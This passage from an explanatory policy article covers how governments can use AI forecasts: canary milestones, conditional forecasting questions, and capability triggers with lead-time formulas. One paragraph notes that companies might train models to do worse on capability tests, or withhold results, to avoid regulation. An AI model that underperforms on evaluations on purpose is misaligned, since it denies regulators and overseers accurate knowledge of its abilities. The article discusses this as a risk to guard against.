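| Cost of preparing | Prepare now | Wait, if delay does no harm | Wait, if delay makes preparation half as effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 million | £30 million | £21 million | £9 million |
| £30 million | £10 million | £16 million | £4 million |

Waiting is best only when preparation is fairly expensive and works just as well later. Changes to benefits systems may not work as well if they are delayed. Sarma and colleagues point out that governments need years of legislation and administrative work to build retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance, so a ministry that waits for mass layoffs will be too late.

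They also set out the argument against always acting early. Premature rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, restrict useful defensive tools and discourage research. These losses are easy to overlook because they are spread out and hard to measure. Officials who can assume a disaster of any size can also justify almost any precaution. If the assumed loss were £200 billion instead of £200 million, the ministry's £10 million would be worth spending at a probability of 0.005%, and nobody can estimate probabilities that small with any confidence.

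Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with measures that help in many futures, such as hiring technical staff, testing AI models and tracking trends. An official can support these without deciding whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive in 2030 or 2050. The advice is sensible, but a government that follows it still faces the harder decision of whether to pay for measures that help in only one future.

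### Choosing which milestones to watch

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a way to find early warnings for AI. A government starts by choosing the event it wants warning of. It asks experts from several fields which milestones AI would have to reach first. It then brings the experts together to map these milestones, with an arrow from each one to any other that it would make easier.

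A canary is a milestone that leads directly to many others, or one that every route to an important later milestone passes through. Progress on a canary suggests that several other advances could soon follow. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest, for example, asking people who run online influence campaigns what stops them from manipulating voters. If they answered that voters soon notice they are talking to software, language experts could map the advances that would make the software more convincing.

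They also tried the method on high-level machine intelligence, which they define as AI that performs as well as an average adult on the mental abilities needed for economically important work. They used interviews with 25 experts and picked out three candidates:

- a way of representing information that keeps separate ideas separate, so that a system can recombine them;
- flexible memory, which would let a system keep learning and revise what it had learned;
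- the ability to reason about things it can't observe, such as another person's intentions.

Cremer and Whittlestone drew the map themselves and present it only as an illustration, so it is weak evidence that these are the right canaries. Engineers may also find a route that isn't on the map. Even the listed milestones can be hard to recognise. Cremer and Whittlestone expected the first canary to underpin grammar and mathematical reasoning. AI models now write grammatical text and have reached gold-medal standard in mathematics, but it isn't obvious whether they represent information in the way that Cremer and Whittlestone had in mind. An official watching for that canary might not have known whether it had appeared, so a canary needs resolution criteria, just as a forecast does.

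The method may also give governments too little time to respond, because later advances could quickly follow a canary. A map of what to build next could help developers move faster. Cremer and Whittlestone would accept some false alarms to miss fewer real warnings, which makes sense if the response to a canary is inexpensive, such as a meeting or a public consultation.

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to choose indicators by how much each would change people's minds about a final outcome. Experts suggest possible events and estimate the probability of the outcome if each event happens and if it doesn't. The study involved 21 AI experts and a group of skilled general forecasters. The outcome was AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, and the researchers published the four nearer-term events that were most informative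 about it.

By this standard, a good indicator must be reasonably likely to appear and must change the forecast substantially when it does. If a sign would raise a scenario's probability from 20% to 90% but has only a 1% chance of appearing, officials' estimate will almost always stay near 20%.

People who disagree about AI may be persuaded by different indicators. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an exercise between people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical. Real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would have changed the sceptics' views most, while the worried group cared more about progress in making AI systems do what their developers intend. A government could avoid some later arguments by choosing a few indicators from each group, because those chosen by only one may not persuade the other.

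### Asking what a policy would change

A minister who learns that a major AI-assisted cyberattack has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether new security rules would help. Sarma and colleagues think this is one reason officials have made so little use of forecasts. They recommend conditional questions, in which forecasters estimate the probability of an outcome under each policy. Forecasters might estimate the chance of an attack if the government adopts the rules and the chance if it does not.

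The difference between the two answers can badly mislead, because governments adopt policies for reasons. Suppose there is a 25% chance that AI hacking is a serious danger. The government is 80% likely to adopt the rules if it is, and 10% likely if it is not. The rules cut the chance of an attack by a third in either case.

| Chance of a major attack | With the rules | Without the rules |
|---|---|---|
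| If the danger is serious | 40% | 60% |
| If the danger is not serious | 2% | 3% |
| Correct answer to the conditional question | 30% | 7% |

The rules reduce the risk in both cases, but the answers in the last row make them look harmful, because a government with the rules probably adopted them in response to a serious danger. An official who read only that row might cancel a useful policy.

One remedy is to ask forecasters to assume the government decides by coin toss, so that its choice doesn't depend on the danger. The correct answers are then about 12% with the rules and 17% without them. Forecasters may struggle to follow this instruction, so they should also explain how they think the policy would work.

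Scoring the two forecasts is also a problem. If the government adopts the rules, only the forecast that assumed adoption can be scored, because nobody will know what would have happened without the rules. Ciocca and colleagues note that IARPA ran a programme called FOCUS from 2017 to 2021 on how to forecast what would have happened in different circumstances.

### Agreeing in advance when to act

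A trigger is an indicator value, agreed in advance, at which a government reviews or changes its policy. Sarma and colleagues give two examples: an AI system that can complete multi-week software projects without help, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either should make a government rethink any plan that assumes AGI is decades away.

Governments could tie security measures to what a model can do in pre-release tests, and tie help for workers to job losses and wages. Support for research and training should continue regardless of the forecasts, because stopping and restarting it is expensive.

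Their report needs careful checking because language models drafted most of it. For example, they put leading models well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles, in their table of indicators, but elsewhere they give the best score as roughly 85%. A government basing a trigger on their figures should go to the original test results.

Sarma and colleagues are wary of "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI models have passed professional exams, and one benchmark after another has become too easy for them, yet no single milestone has produced a dramatic change in policy. Officials may disagree about what a result means, and the right response may depend on unforeseen events. Sarma and colleagues would therefore use indicators to organise regular reviews.

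*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues for firmer commitments, under which a set response should follow if a test shows that a model has a dangerous ability. The government then does not have to predict when that will happen, but it must settle beforehand "who will act, and with what authority, resources, and expertise". This might have sped up the Australian government's response to the Medicare breach.

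A government could combine the two approaches by committing to a review rather than a particular response. In November 2025, for example, British ministers could have agreed that a named official would review the country's cyber defences within 30 days if AI's hacking ability began to double in less than six months. The AI Security Institute's February estimate of 4.7 months would have triggered the review, up to three months before the public learned that two new models had broken the trend. It's easy to choose six months in hindsight, but almost any agreed threshold would have made the February estimate harder to ignore.

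### Setting a trigger early enough

A trigger is too late if the government needs a year to prepare and the danger arrives in six months. Officials can work backwards instead. If a measure becomes dangerous at the value *V*, doubles every *d* months, and the government needs *L* months to prepare, the trigger should be

*V* / 2^(*L* / *d*).

Suppose a government needs 12 months to prepare for AI that can complete a two-week software project, or 80 hours of skilled work. If AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, doubles every four months, it will double three times in a year, so the government should start preparing when the horizon reaches 10 hours. Allowing another two months for testing and publishing results would lower this trigger to about 7 hours. If the doubling time then fell to three months, a 10-hour trigger would give only nine months' notice.

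A low trigger is also easier to measure. METR warned in May 2026 that its estimates are unreliable above 16 hours, so it could not say with confidence when a model had reached 80 hours. Its estimates had probably passed 10 hours by then, so a government that had adopted a 10-hour trigger would already be preparing.

Companies can also distort the measures. Sarma and colleagues mention that Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public ranking, and that OpenAI funded the development of the FrontierMath test and had access to most of its problems. Companies usually want high scores for publicity. If a high score brought new regulation, they might want a low one, and could train a model to do worse on the test or withhold the result. Private test questions and independent testers would make it harder to manipulate scores in either direction.

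A test can also miss a danger entirely. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that benchmarks often fail to capture important abilities, which makes it hard to infer a level of risk from a score or draw a clear red line. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), requested by the state's governor, describes thresholds as imperfect but necessary. It recommends that governments be able to change both what a threshold measures and the value at which it is set.

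The trigger for automated AI research is the hardest to use, because only the companies can see how much of the work AI does. One company might count lines of code, another the hours its researchers save, and a third the projects that AI leads. The same company could be above 50% on one measure and far below it on another. Sarma and colleagues want companies to agree on standard internal measures now, so that they could share them with governments later. *The Closing Window* goes further, calling for compulsory reporting of AI capabilities and legal protection for employees who expose what their company hides.

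Sarma and colleagues also call for independent teams to challenge the assumptions in influential forecasts, and for new forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. The tournaments would gradually show whose forecasts deserve attention. But Sarma and colleagues concede that much of this work would come too late if AGI arrives within one to four years, as some company leaders expect. A government that takes that possibility seriously should start with steps it can finish in weeks, such as naming the official who will act when a trigger is met.
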